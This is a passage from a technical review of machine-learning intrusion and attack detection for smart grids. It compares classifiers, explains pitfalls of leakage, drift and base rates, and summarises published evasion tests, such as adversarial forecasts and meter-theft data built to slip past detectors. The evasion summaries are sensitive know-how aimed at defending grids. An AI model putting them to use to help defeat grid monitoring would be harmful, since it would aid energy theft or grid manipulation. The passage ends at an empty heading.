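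A detector trained with oversampling can have high accuracy and still miss rare attacks. *Intrusion Detection Method Based on SMOTE Transformation for Smart Grid Cybersecurity* reports 99.79% accuracy on NSL-KDD with a method similar to a random forest. On data with the same mix of traffic classes as the NSL-KDD training set, a classifier could reach that accuracy while missing every attempt to gain administrator rights.

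### Perfect scores on IEC 60870-5-104

*Resilient cybersecurity in smart grid ICS communication using BLAKE3-driven dynamic key rotation* (Dokku, Raj and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2025) tested six classifiers, none of them naive Bayes, on IEC 60870-5-104 traffic from Brno University of Technology. The paper describes this traffic as a mixture of real and simulated behaviour. The random forest, the support vector machine and four kinds of gradient boosting all scored 1.00 for accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

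Dokku and colleagues state that they used SMOTE only on the training data, which avoids the leak described above. However, they also applied "strategic transformations" to the normal data, which changed it substantially and raised the correlation between the sender's and receiver's port numbers to 0.75. They describe no matching change to the attack data. If they made none, a classifier could tell normal records from attacks just by recognising which ones had been altered.

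The paper's traffic counts strengthen this suspicion. Two machines exchanged 99.7% of all traffic. One received 68.6% of the records labelled as attacks and the other 31.3%. Subtracting the attacks from the total leaves traffic divided almost the same way, 68% to 32%. Scans, floods and a rogue device would be unlikely to preserve that ratio, so the "attack" records probably include a lot of ordinary traffic from recordings in which an attack took place. No classifier should be able to tell ordinary traffic in one file from ordinary traffic in another without a single error unless something unrelated to the attacks distinguishes the files, as the transformation could.

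This is an inference from the published figures, but lower scores in other studies are another reason to be cautious about the perfect ones. *Sistem Deteksi Serangan Siber pada Jaringan SCADA Protokol IEC 60870-5-104* reports 99.05% for both a decision tree and a random forest on traffic from a physical testbed. The study balanced the classes by discarding cases from the larger one. *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Deep Learning Model for Intrusion Detection in Smart Grid* (Alsaiari and Ilyas, 2025) lists earlier results of only 66% for a random forest and 83% for a decision tree on the 2022 testbed dataset for the same protocol. Those scores may be lower because naming each type of attack is a harder task.

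Alsaiari and Ilyas's own detector combines a convolutional network with one that processes sequences. Its accuracy was 99.70% on that dataset and 99.68% on DNP3. Attacks made up about 91% of both test sets, so a detector that always raised an alarm would be about 91% accurate. For DNP3, the published precision and recall imply one missed attack out of 2,000 and six false alarms in 200 normal flows, a 3% false-alarm rate that isn't apparent from the accuracy figure.

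### Newer comparisons on general network data

*Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning based Intrusion Detection in Realistic IoT Networks* (2026) compared machine-learning methods for intrusion detection on Gotham, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, using about 7 million test records in six classes. Naive Bayes was the weakest method, with an accuracy of 56% and a macro-F1 of 0.43.

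Its errors differed from those on NSL-KDD. It recognised almost all normal traffic, so it raised very few false alarms, but it classified about 37% of the attack records as normal. It also misidentified the type of many attacks. Only 7% of the records it labelled as password guessing were password guessing. An operator would have received an alarm for most attacks, but often with the wrong attack type.

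Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, tested three methods on UNSW-NB15 and on TON_IoT, a dataset of traffic from household and industrial devices. They trained on 70% of each dataset and tested on the rest. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their published accuracy, precision and recall.

| | UNSW-NB15: accuracy / recall / false alarms | TON_IoT: accuracy / recall / false alarms |
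|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 81.5% / 82.7% / 21% | 77.3% / 99.9% / 95% |
| Logistic regression | 89.5% / 97.2% / 24% | 88.1% / 99.8% / 50% |
| Random forest | 95.1% / 96.1% / 7% | 99.8% / 99.9% / 0.6% |

On the TON_IoT dataset, naive Bayes flagged almost every record as an attack. Its 77.3% accuracy is barely above the 76% that a detector would get by flagging every record. The high recall does show that naive Bayes detected many attacks, as the paper says, but this is of little use when it also flagged 95% of normal traffic.

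Random forests can also run with fewer features. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Classifiers for Lightweight IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) cut the number from 38 to 20 without reducing overall performance. The smaller model was 99.1% accurate and wrongly flagged 20 of 17,805 normal records. These figures imply roughly 300 missed attacks, or a recall of about 98%.

### Does the ranking hold across datasets?

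Naive Bayes came last in the 2020 four-way comparison and on the Gotham, UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT datasets. On DNP3, it came last among the five methods that Alani and colleagues tested with all 96 features. It also came last, with 68% accuracy, in the earlier DNP3 results that Alsaiari and Ilyas list. A neural network leads that list with 99.0%. Kelli, Radoglou-Grammatikis and colleagues (2022) reported the same accuracy for their neural network in *Attacking and Defending DNP3 ICS/SCADA Systems*.

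The exceptions are mostly in tests on the KDD family of datasets. *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025) lists a test on KDD Cup 99 in which naive Bayes reached 91.2%, higher than two of the six other classifiers and only 2.5 percentage points below the random forest. In another test, on NSL-KDD, it scored 0.79 and a support vector machine scored 0.75. It also outperformed a support vector machine in the companion study of 2020. With only 12 features, it matched logistic regression on DNP3.

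The scores are much less stable than the ranking. Hossain and colleagues list earlier accuracies of 46.4% and 80.5% for naive Bayes on TON_IoT. For random forests on UNSW-NB15, the earlier accuracies range from 74.0% to 90.4%, so some forests did worse than the naive Bayes classifier that Hossain and colleagues trained. Choices such as which records to remove and how to code the features can matter more than the choice of classifier, so comparing methods across papers is unreliable.

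The random forest's lead also depends on training and testing with data from the same source. When Hossain and colleagues trained the classifiers on UNSW-NB15 and tested them on TON_IoT, logistic regression outperformed the random forest, and naive Bayes still ranked last.

For a meter or gateway that cannot run a random forest, a single decision tree looks like a better choice than naive Bayes. In the 2020 comparison, the tree took 0.04 milliseconds per connection and made about a sixth as many errors as naive Bayes. On DNP3 it kept an F1 of 0.974 with 12 features. Duplicates in the test data may have inflated that score, but the F1 for naive Bayes was 0.4 lower.

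## Why performance falls outside the original test

A test score describes how a detector performs on data that resemble the test data. Once the detector is in use, attacks may be rarer than in the training data, customers may change how they use electricity, and attackers may use methods that the training data did not include. Any such difference between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes data drift, where known behaviours only become more or less common, from concept drift, where the behaviours themselves change. Concept drift can be harder to notice because the data as a whole may look the same even though the boundary between normal behaviour and attacks has moved.

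### What each change does to naive Bayes

If attacks become rarer than in the training data, the prior in Gaussian naive Bayes becomes wrong. A change in customers' habits makes the means and variances for normal hours wrong, and usually those for attack hours too, because an attack hour is an ordinary hour with something added. A new kind of attack makes only the means and variances for attack hours wrong.

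The earlier example with a single reading shows roughly how much performance can change. The reading is the gap between actual and forecast consumption, with a mean of 0 in normal hours, a mean of 2 in attack hours and a variance of 1 in both. One hour in 100 is an attack hour, and the detector raises an alarm when the reading is above 3.3. The table shows how this same detector performs when the data change.

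| Change in the data | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.05% | 67% |
| One attack hour in 10,000 | 10% | 0.05% | 2% |
| All readings rise by 1 | 38% | 1.1% | 26% |
| All readings fall by 1 | 1% | 0.001% | 93% |
| Variance doubles in both classes | 18% | 1.0% | 16% |
| Attack raises the reading by 1 instead of 2 | 1% | 0.05% | 18% |
| Attack lowers the reading by 2 | almost 0 | 0.05% | almost 0 |

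When attacks become rarer, the detector still ranks hours in the same order, so an operator who knows the new frequency can correct for it by moving the threshold. Moving the threshold also corrects for a uniform rise in consumption if the detector uses one feature, but usually not if it uses several, because each feature shifts by a different amount and the ranking changes.

Performance falls most when an attack moves readings in the unexpected direction. For a reading of −3, the log-likelihood ratio is −8, so by the formula the reading is about 3,000 times as likely under normal operation as under an attack. At lower readings, the calculated probability of an attack is even closer to zero.

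### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Researchers often train on data in which about half the cases are attacks, as Hatalis and colleagues did. A reading of 3 has a likelihood ratio of 54.6, so equal priors give a probability of attack of 54.6 / 55.6, or 98%. With the 1% prior used earlier, the same reading gave a probability of 36%.

A detector with equal priors and a 50% threshold raises an alarm at any reading above 1. It then flags 16% of normal hours, and with a true prior of 1% only about one alarm in 20 is real. The correction is simple:

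correct score = score + ln(true prior odds) − ln(training prior odds)

Here the score falls from 4 to −0.6. But the operator has to know the true prior, which can't be estimated from past attacks because no large load-altering attack is on record. A prior that is wrong by a factor of ten shifts every score by 2.3.

Even the right prior does not make the evidence stronger. If π is the share of hours under attack, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

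precision = π*r* / [π*r* + (1 − π)*f*]

A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would look excellent in most of the published tests. But if one hour in 10,000 is an attack hour, then in a million hours it would detect 95 of the 100 attack hours and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. A single household would have one or two false alarms a week, but a utility monitoring 10,000 households would get about 100 an hour. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%.

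*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits this argument to Axelsson and cites measurements by Yang and colleagues from a real security operations centre, a team that monitors an organisation's computer systems. The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business reason. Many of the unhelpful alerts were therefore not errors by the detection rules.

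One response is to fix the false-alarm rate first and then maximise recall. Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues did this for a detector of flooding attacks on industrial networks in *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026). They point out that if a threshold is chosen to meet a 1% limit on sample data, the false-alarm rate on new data will exceed that limit about half the time, even if the traffic has not changed, because the threshold partly fits random variation in the sample. With 20,000 independent normal cases, the designer would have to allow at most 176 false alarms in the sample, instead of 200, to be 95% sure of staying within the limit. At a limit of 0.01%, the same sample allows only two false alarms, which is too few to set a threshold reliably.

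### When normal consumption changes

Demand management itself changes consumption patterns, because a new tariff moves electricity use to other hours. Heating and cooling vary with the seasons, a heat pump makes electricity use depend much more on the weather, and an electric car adds a large load for a few hours at a time. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) lists load changes and seasons among the causes of drift in grid measurements.

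Retraining on the new data does not always restore performance. Suppose an electric car raises the household's reading by 6 in a tenth of all hours. After retraining, the normal mean is 0.6 and the variance 4.2. A reading of 3, which used to be three standard deviations above the normal mean, is now only 1.2 standard deviations above it. Charging causes fewer false alarms, but a smaller attack now falls within the wider normal range. A feature recording whether the car is charging would help more than new means and variances.

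Liao, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *TADA*, measured how much accuracy a neural network lost across seasons. They took seven years of real electricity demand data from New England, scaled it to a simulated 30-node grid and generated 142 measurements a minute. They inserted false measurements in some of the data. They trained the network on one season from 2015–2018 and tested it on each season from 2019–2021. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

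| Trained on | Tested on winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 8.9 | 25.2 | 11.2 | 20.7 |
| Spring | 18.7 | 13.0 | 19.1 | 6.4 |
| Summer | 17.6 | 27.2 | 7.3 | 23.8 |
| Autumn | 11.5 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

The smallest losses mostly occurred between seasons with similar demand. In the training years, demand averaged about 15,400 megawatts in summer and 12,700 in spring, and a network trained on summer lost 27 points in spring. Even within the same season, the network lost 7 to 13 points from one period to the other. The season is probably not the only cause, because the attacks also hit different parts of the grid. The study used measurements from the main grid, where individual habits average out, so it does not show how large the loss would be for a single household.

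### How shuffling hides the loss

A test can miss such changes if researchers shuffle the data before dividing it into training and test sets. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this shuffling in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*. They divided a public dataset of paired network traffic and electrical measurements into half-second windows. Each window has 22 features from electrical measurements, such as voltage and current, and 12 from network traffic, such as the number of packets. A random forest of 300 trees classified 1,529 windows as normal operation or one of five kinds of attack, including false data injection and ransomware.

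| Test | How they divided the data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Five parts, with windows assigned at random | 0.96 |
| Blocked | Five parts, with neighbouring windows kept together | 0.93 |
| Time-ordered | Training on earlier windows and testing on the next 15%, from eight starting points | 0.88 |
| Final part held out | Training on the first 75% and testing on the last 25% | 0.80 |

Two windows half a second apart are nearly identical. In each round of the shuffled test, four fifths of the windows are in the training set, so about 96% of test windows have at least one immediate neighbour there. The forest can give a test window its neighbour's label without having learned anything general about the attack. The score then measures how well the forest labels moments nearly identical to those in its training data, and doesn't measure how well it would detect an attack next month.

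Keeping neighbours together removes most of this leak and lowers the score by 0.03. The further fall to 0.88 comes from changes over time. Less training data could also lower the score, but the later starting points had more training data and generally did worse. Results from the eight starting points ranged from 0.77 to 0.97, so the average is a better guide than the single figure of 0.80.

Hoque and colleagues repeated the shuffled and time-ordered tests with four other methods:

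| Method | Shuffled | Time-ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Neural network, one window | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Neural network, five consecutive windows | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The network that used five consecutive windows had the best shuffled score and the largest drop in the time-ordered test. Its inputs overlap with those of neighbouring cases, so shuffling helped it most. In the time-ordered test, all the methods except logistic regression scored within 0.03 of each other, and each of them had dropped by more than that from its shuffled score. Hoque and colleagues did not test naive Bayes. Near-copies in the training data should help naive Bayes less, but with shuffling, its means and variances would still include data recorded after the case being classified.

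Even 0.88 is probably too high. The researchers who made the dataset recorded each kind of attack in a separate session, so the forest may partly have recognised the session instead of the attack. Its two most important features were the number of packets and their total size, which could easily differ between sessions for reasons unrelated to the attack. Splitting by time does not solve this, because the training and test windows for each attack still come from the same session. The 1,529 windows also total less than 13 minutes, so the drop from 0.96 to 0.88 cannot be used to estimate the loss over a season or after a change of tariff. These attackers also did not try to mislead the classifier, and deliberate evasion lowered the scores further.

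In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) split the data by whole attack campaign instead of by window. One campaign can produce thousands of similar connections, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and some in the test set. On CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset of computer-network traffic, a random forest had an F1 of 0.997 with a random split. When Campos tested on campaigns that were absent from training, the best model had an F1 of 0.596 and missed more than half of the attack records.

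Leakage explains only part of that fall. On a corrected version of the dataset, with better labels and fewer errors in how packets were grouped into connections, the best model reached 0.949 on held-out campaigns. Errors in the original data therefore account for much of the low score. Some held-out campaigns used a tool that did not appear in the training data, so the test also measures the effect of unfamiliar attacks.

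### Other networks and unfamiliar attacks

Moving a detector to another network can change the priors, normal behaviour and attacks at once. Hossain and colleagues also trained their three classifiers on one of their two datasets and tested them on the other. The false-alarm rates again follow from their published figures.

| | UNSW-NB15 to TON_IoT: recall / false alarms | TON_IoT to UNSW-NB15: recall / false alarms |
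|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 5.4% / 2% | 3.0% / 4% |
| Logistic regression | 99.8% / about 100% | 46.5% / 76% |
| Random forest | 38.1% / 62% | 52.7% / 84% |

Naive Bayes detected more than 80% of attacks when trained and tested on the same dataset, whether UNSW-NB15 or TON_IoT. When trained on either one and tested on the other, it missed at least 94%. Packet counts were widely spread in UNSW-NB15 and mostly low in TON_IoT, so the means and variances learned from one dataset fit the other badly.

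In the first direction, neither classifier would have been useful. Naive Bayes missed nearly every attack and was 25.9% accurate. Logistic regression was 77.8% accurate, but that was because it flagged almost every record and about 78% of the test records were attacks.

The comparison overstates the effect of changing datasets, because Hossain and colleagues used only the seven features the two datasets share for the test across datasets, but the full set for the test within each one. In the second direction, all three classifiers flagged a larger share of normal records than of attacks, which is worse than guessing. One possible cause is that the same number stood for different things in the two datasets. Hossain and colleagues converted protocol names into numbers and rescaled the features, but do not say whether they used the same codes and scales for both.

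In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) kept the same 16 features across all datasets. They trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of industrial-network traffic. F1 was about 0.97 on held-out Edge-IIoTset data, but fell to 0.18–0.28 on Gotham and 0.09–0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, a dataset from an industrial control testbed.

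Hakim and colleagues traced much of the fall to the port, a number that identifies the service a message is for. They had grouped port numbers into four categories to stop the classifiers from memorising exact values. The tree then relied heavily on the category "no destination port", which applied to 40.5% of the attack records in the training data but only 0.42% of those in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021. For naive Bayes, learning a probability of 40.5% when the true one is 0.42% would be an error of nearly 100 times, and the other features would have to offset this error. WUSTL-IIoT-2021 also lacks four of the 16 features, which Hakim and colleagues set to zero, and this may explain some of the loss on that dataset.

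Their results also show that changing the mix of classes can make F1 misleading. The decision tree's F1 was 0.53 on a sample of WUSTL-IIoT-2021 that contained more attacks than usual, and 0.13 with the natural share of attacks, 7.3%. On both samples, recall was 97.6%, and the published figures imply that the tree flagged about 99% of normal records. A detector that always raised an alarm would have had almost the same F1 as the tree on each sample.

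### What retraining costs

Naive Bayes can keep adding new readings to its running totals, but old readings slow the adjustment. After 1,000 normal hours averaging 0 and another 100 averaging 1, the stored mean is only 0.09. Giving older readings less weight speeds up the adjustment, but it makes the estimates less reliable and a slow attack more likely to become part of "normal".

Drift detectors can help decide when to discard old data. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* recommends ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent data that grows while the data are stable and shrinks when they change. The same review warns that two other common drift detectors are prone to false alarms. Drift detection alone also cannot show whether consumption rose because of a heat pump or an attack.

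The main difficulty in retraining is getting labelled data. Hakim and colleagues gave their classifiers small labelled samples from Gotham. The decision tree did not improve until it had 14,805 labelled records, when its F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64. One neural network reached 0.59 with 2,961 records but fell to 0.43 with 14,805. Another barely improved, and the third did not improve at all. Computing time was a minor concern, since the tree trained in 0.2 seconds and the slowest network in 85. The comparison slightly favours the tree because it could reuse its original training data, while the networks were adjusted using only the new sample.

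Transfer learning tries to reuse what a model learned from old data so that it needs fewer new labels. Liao and colleagues used a form called domain-adversarial training, which trains three networks together. One turns measurements into features, another uses them to detect attacks, and a third tries to work out whether the features came from the old or the new season. Training adjusts the first network so that the second succeeds and the third fails:

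total loss = detection loss − λ × season-guessing loss

The features that remain should be useful for detecting attacks but contain little information about the season. Accuracy in the new seasons ranged from 93% to 98% and averaged 95.6%, compared with 72.6% for a support vector machine without transfer learning.

Because transfer learning takes effort, Liao and colleagues first estimated from unlabelled data how much accuracy the old model would lose. Their estimates were typically within about two percentage points. They judged transfer unnecessary when the loss was under 10 points, as it was for four of the 16 pairs of seasons. The method needs no labels for the new season, but attacks made up at least 5% of the unlabelled data in these experiments, and a utility that has never been attacked cannot supply such data.

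*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids with Modeling Errors* (2021) trains a network on simulated data with attacks while adapting it to real data that contain only normal operation, and then fine-tunes it. Training therefore requires no real attack data, but the detector still depends on how realistic the simulated attacks are.

Transfer learning can also help with unfamiliar attacks. Zhang and Yan (2019), in *Domain-Adversarial Transfer Learning for Robust Intrusion Detection in the Smart Grid*, trained classifiers on falsified measurements and tested them on injected commands. A random forest improved from 51.4% to 88.2% accuracy, but an ordinary neural network improved only from 83.0% to 84.5%, so the benefit depended heavily on how badly the original classifier had done. Zhang and Yan did not test naive Bayes.

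### What the features leave out

Retraining does not help if an attack leaves the features unchanged. Hoque and colleagues tested this on real traffic in the grid protocol IEC 60870-5-104. They divided the traffic into 7,107 two-minute windows, 637 of which contained attacks. They used only information from message headers, such as which devices communicated, how often and with what type of message. The false-alarm rate was 2.4%, or about six in an eight-hour shift.

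| Attack | Recall | 95% interval | Attack windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking reports | 98% | 92–100% | 65 |
| Replaying old messages | 87% | 79–92% | 105 |
| Intercepting and altering messages | 35% | 29–42% | 207 |
| Impersonating a device | 32% | 25–40% | 148 |
| Changing a value | 11% | 6–18% | 112 |

The first two attacks are structural, meaning they change the number or pattern of messages. The other three mainly alter values in the message body, which the classifier did not receive. Hoque and colleagues also scored each window by how unusual its commands were, but none of the attacks introduced a new type of command, and only the interception attack raised the score.

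If a meter reports one kilowatt-hour instead of four in an otherwise identical message, the true and false reports have the same header features. A classifier that uses only these features must therefore give both reports the same answer. In naive Bayes, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of attack stays at the prior. A larger neural network would have the same limitation. It could detect more false reports only by flagging more true ones, so its recall would equal its false-alarm rate.

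The recall of 11% for changed values is above the false-alarm rate of 2.4%, so those attacks probably left some traces in the traffic. Better features might pick up these traces more reliably. But Hoque and colleagues tested this traffic with five-fold cross-validation and do not mention keeping it in time order, so training on windows next to the test windows may also have raised the recall.

They tested the explanation on a simulated 14-node grid, where they controlled what each attack changed. In this test, the physical features measured how inconsistent the readings were with one another.

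| Features | Structural attack | Crude false values | Consistent false values | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 100% | 6% | 6% | 5.9% |
| Physical | 6% | 99% | 7% | 6.2% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% | 6.2% |

Physical readings become inconsistent when an attacker changes only some of them. If four homes each use 4 kWh but one reports only 1 kWh, the reported total is 13 kWh, while the substation measures 16 kWh (ignoring line losses). If the attacker also lowers the substation reading by 3 kWh, the mismatch disappears. In the simulation, the classifier's recall on such consistent attacks was 6% to 7%, almost exactly its false-alarm rate, whichever features it used. The traffic in this experiment was also simulated, so the result confirms the logic more than it adds evidence about real networks.

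The results from Hakim and colleagues show the same limit. Their 16 features can form at most 1,024 combinations, and a classifier must give the same answer for any two records with the same combination. Changing the classifier therefore made almost no difference on the original network, where the decision tree and one of the neural networks disagreed on only 5 of 59,893 test records.

Additional information can help detect attacks that a different classifier would still miss. Hoque and colleagues caught many of the consistent false values with a separate test that compared the estimated state of the grid with its usual range of states. For the water heater, the missing information might be the price the utility sent. A detector that has only the price the heater received cannot distinguish a plausible false price from a true one. Comparing that price with a second copy, delivered by a route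 the attacker does not control, would reveal the difference without any training data.

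## What published tests of evasion and poisoning found

Evasion and poisoning tests try to mislead the classifier, which most of the tests described so far did not do. In an evasion test, researchers alter attack data and measure how much of it a trained detector then classifies as normal. In a poisoning test, they corrupt the training data. Detectors had high failure rates in evasion tests on demand forecasts, but all of them were neural networks. A test on power-system data included naive Bayes, which was barely better than guessing even before the researchers altered the data.

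### What the attacker knows and can change

In a white-box test, the attacker knows the detector fully. Takiddin, Ismail and Serpedin tested theft detectors this way in *Robust Detection of Electricity Theft Against Evasion Attacks in Smart Grids*. In a black-box test, the attacker doesn't know the detector's internals but may still have a lot of other information. For example, the attacker in Zhang and Sikdar's 2021 test, reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning Against False Data Injection Attack Detection for Smart Grid*, had all the detector's training data and used them to build a substitute. A substitute helps the attacker because data altered to fool one model often fool another, a property called transferability.

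In *Penetrating the Power Grid*, Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek (2025) assume the attacker is an insider, such as a system administrator, who knows the features and has data from the same grid but does not know which algorithm the detector uses. They criticise earlier studies for assuming that attackers know everything or can make unlimited attempts without being noticed.

Another difference is whether the attacker changes something in the world or only the numbers that reach the classifier. A customer with a hacked meter can report a lower reading, but nobody can directly set a feature such as the average packet size on a network, because it depends on all the other traffic.

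Accounting and physics also limit what an attacker can do. A false forecast that adds 20 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in the evening raises the day's total by 20 kWh unless the attacker lowers other hours. Sensors on the same grid should also agree with one another. The tests enforced these limits to very different degrees:

| Data | What the attacker knows | What the attacker changes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
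| Demand forecasts, 2021 | The detector, or only its training data | A community's forecast | None on the daily total |
| Demand forecasts, 2022 and 2024 | Five detectors, but not the three others tested | A community's forecast | Daily total stays almost the same |
| Household meter readings | The detector | A customer's own readings | Changes stay small |
| Power-system measurements and logs | The features and similar data | The classifier's inputs | Changes stay small |
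| Network traffic and electrical measurements | The detector's answers, in the strongest tests | The classifier's inputs | Changes stay small |
| Simulated 14-node grid | The grid and the detector's answers | The apparent state of the grid | Readings satisfy the grid's equations |

### Altered demand forecasts

The three studies by Zhang and Sikdar deal with the attack that Dayaratne and colleagues described, in which a false peak in the forecast drives other households away from the half-hour when the attacker wants cheap electricity. The 2021 study used the same data and the same kind of convolutional network, which detected about 65% of false forecasts that were not designed to evade it.

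Zhang and Sikdar altered 10,000 normal forecasts with each of four methods, three of them from earlier research. An altered forecast counted as an attack only if it raised the forecast for some half-hour by at least 0.1% of the day's demand. The table shows the lowest recall they report for each method.

| Method | Recall, white-box | Recall, black-box |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.07% | 42% |
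| Older method A | 0% | 71% |
| Older method B | 25% | 63% |
| Older method C | 94% | 98% |

Attackers with full knowledge of the detector could use two of the methods to get practically every attack past it. When attackers lacked that knowledge, even the best method left 42% of the attacks detectable. The detector caught a larger share of attacks that used Method C than of ordinary attacks.

However, recall leaves out failed attempts. In the black-box test, the new method never produced more than 1,062 undetected attacks from the 10,000 forecasts, so at a recall of 42%, at most about 1,840 of the altered forecasts counted as attacks. Method A looks weaker by recall but got 2,512 attacks past the detector. Which method is more dangerous therefore depends on whether the attacker can discard failed attempts before sending anything.

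In *Ensemble and Transfer Adversarial Attack on Smart Grid Demand-Response Mechanisms* (2022), Zhang and Sikdar addressed two weaknesses of such attacks. Data made with one substitute model often failed to fool other detectors, and a change in the day's total demand could alert the utility. They used five kinds of neural network to produce the altered data and kept the total nearly constant. They then tested the data on those five networks and on three others not used to produce it.

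In 2024, Zhang and Sikdar refined the method in *A Novel Adversarial FDI Attack and Defense Mechanism for Smart Grid Demand-Response*, again using the data from 168 Texas homes. The table gives the share of altered forecasts that passed as normal. For each study, it shows the version that did best on the unseen detectors and, for comparison, the best older method.

| Detector | 2022 method | 2024 method | Best older method |
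|---|---|---|---|
| Five known networks, average | 94% | 91% | 78% |
| Unseen convolutional network | 47% | 57% | 60% |
| Unseen feed-forward network | 82% | 83% | 78% |
| Unseen recurrent network | 91% | 88% | 82% |
| Three unseen networks, average | 73% | 76% | 74% |

On average, 91% of the forecasts passed in the 2024 white-box tests and 76% in the black-box tests. Against unseen detectors, the new method was only slightly better than the best older one, and against the convolutional network it was slightly worse. Its clearer advantage was that it changed the day's total about a sixth as much, so a utility that checks only daily totals would be less likely to notice it.

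The 76% is a share of all 10,000 altered forecasts, including some that no longer raised any half-hour enough to count as an attack. Among those that did count, the three unseen detectors, which had received no defensive training, missed about 83%.

A utility could notice such an attack in other ways. Zhang and Sikdar left out the conventional checks for bad data that grid operators use. The false peak would also not occur the next day, so repeated attacks would leave a record of forecasts that were wrong in the same direction. The studies measured whether the data passed the detector, but not how much money the attacker saved. Dayaratne and colleagues had estimated the savings from false demand, but did not study forecasts that also lower demand in other half-hours to keep the total constant.

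The three studies are also not fully independent. All of them use data from the same Texas project, and the 2022 and 2024 papers report identical pass rates for the older methods. The studies are good evidence that an attacker with similar data can easily mislead neural detectors of this kind, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who has never had access to such data.

### A support vector machine and a random forest

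Takiddin and colleagues studied customers who hack their own meters to lower their bills. They used half-hourly readings from 3,000 Irish homes over 18 months and simulated six kinds of theft, such as reporting a fixed fraction of true consumption or reporting evening use as if it happened in cheaper hours. They then added readings altered to evade the detector, which made up as much as 15% of the test data. The table shows results for the strongest of their three evasion attacks.

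| Detector | Recall before | Recall after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 89.2% | 66.7% | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Feed-forward network | 90.8% | 70.4% | 9.3% | 29.7% |
| Recurrent network | 91.5% | 71.6% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Autoencoder | 94.1% | 76.7% | 5.2% | 23.2% |

The autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce honest readings and flags those it reproduces badly. It lost 17 percentage points of recall. The support vector machine, a simpler method, was somewhat more vulnerable and lost 22 points.

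The recall of 66.7% covers a mixture of ordinary and altered thefts, and thefts made up about half of the test data. If the support vector machine still caught 89% of the ordinary thefts, it caught only about 3% to 14% of the altered ones, depending on whether these replaced ordinary thefts or were added to them. More altered readings would have lowered the overall recall further, so the figure does not measure how well the detector would do against a thief who always evades.

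False alarms tripled for the support vector machine, although adding altered thefts to the test data should not change how a trained detector classifies honest customers. The researchers may have counted some of the altered readings as honest, or rescaled the data after adding them. The paper doesn't explain the increase, which makes it weaker evidence than the fall in recall.

In the paper's example, ordinary and evasive thefts both take about 5 kWh a day on average, so the thief need not steal less to avoid detection. But the detectors used each customer's readings in isolation, and comparing the readings with a substation meter could still reveal missing energy.

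Hoque and colleagues also tested their six-class random forest against attackers of increasing strength:

| Attacker | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
| Tries random changes | 0.79 |
| Uses a neural network as a substitute | 0.80 |
| Adapts to the forest's own answers, changing electrical features | 0.67 |
| Does the same but also changes traffic features | 0.34 |

The substitute did no more damage than random changes. Many evasion methods calculate how a small change in each input would affect a model's output, but a forest's output changes in steps, which gives these methods little information to use. The drop to 0.67 shows that a forest that withstands such a test can still fail against an attacker who sees its outputs.

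Hoque and colleagues say these attacks would not be feasible on a real grid. The attacker edits the classifier's features directly, and nothing ensures that the edited values could occur together. They treat the results as a limit on the damage that changes of this size could do, which is slightly too strong because a search may miss the most damaging change. The macro-F1 scores also do not show how many attacks were classified as normal, because mistaking one of the six classes for another, such as ransomware for false data injection, lowers the score even when the operator would still get an alarm.

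A separate test on a simulated 14-node grid examined whether physical limits protect a detector. Every altered set of readings had to satisfy the simulation's power-flow equations. The forest's macro-F1 still fell from 0.97 to 0.33. Because the test had two classes of equal size, a detector that never raised an alarm would also score 0.33. In a version where the attacker also had to achieve a particular false effect, recall fell to 26%.

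The simulation used simplified, linear equations, which make evasion easier than on a real grid. Hoque and colleagues tested attacks designed with those equations against a full model. The standard check for bad data stopped flagging the attacks only once the attacker knew roughly half or more of the grid's layout. Attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to detect because they made large changes that clearly did not fit together.

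CUSUM, the change-point detector that did best in Hatalis and colleagues' simulated neighbourhood, can also fail when an attacker changes values slowly. Hoque and colleagues applied it to forecast errors on the full model of the grid. It detected every false value that grew quickly but only 10% of those that grew most slowly, not far above its false-alarm rate of about 5%, because the forecast had adapted to the slow change. On a larger, 118-node grid, it detected 14% of the slowest attacks.

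### Evidence on naive Bayes

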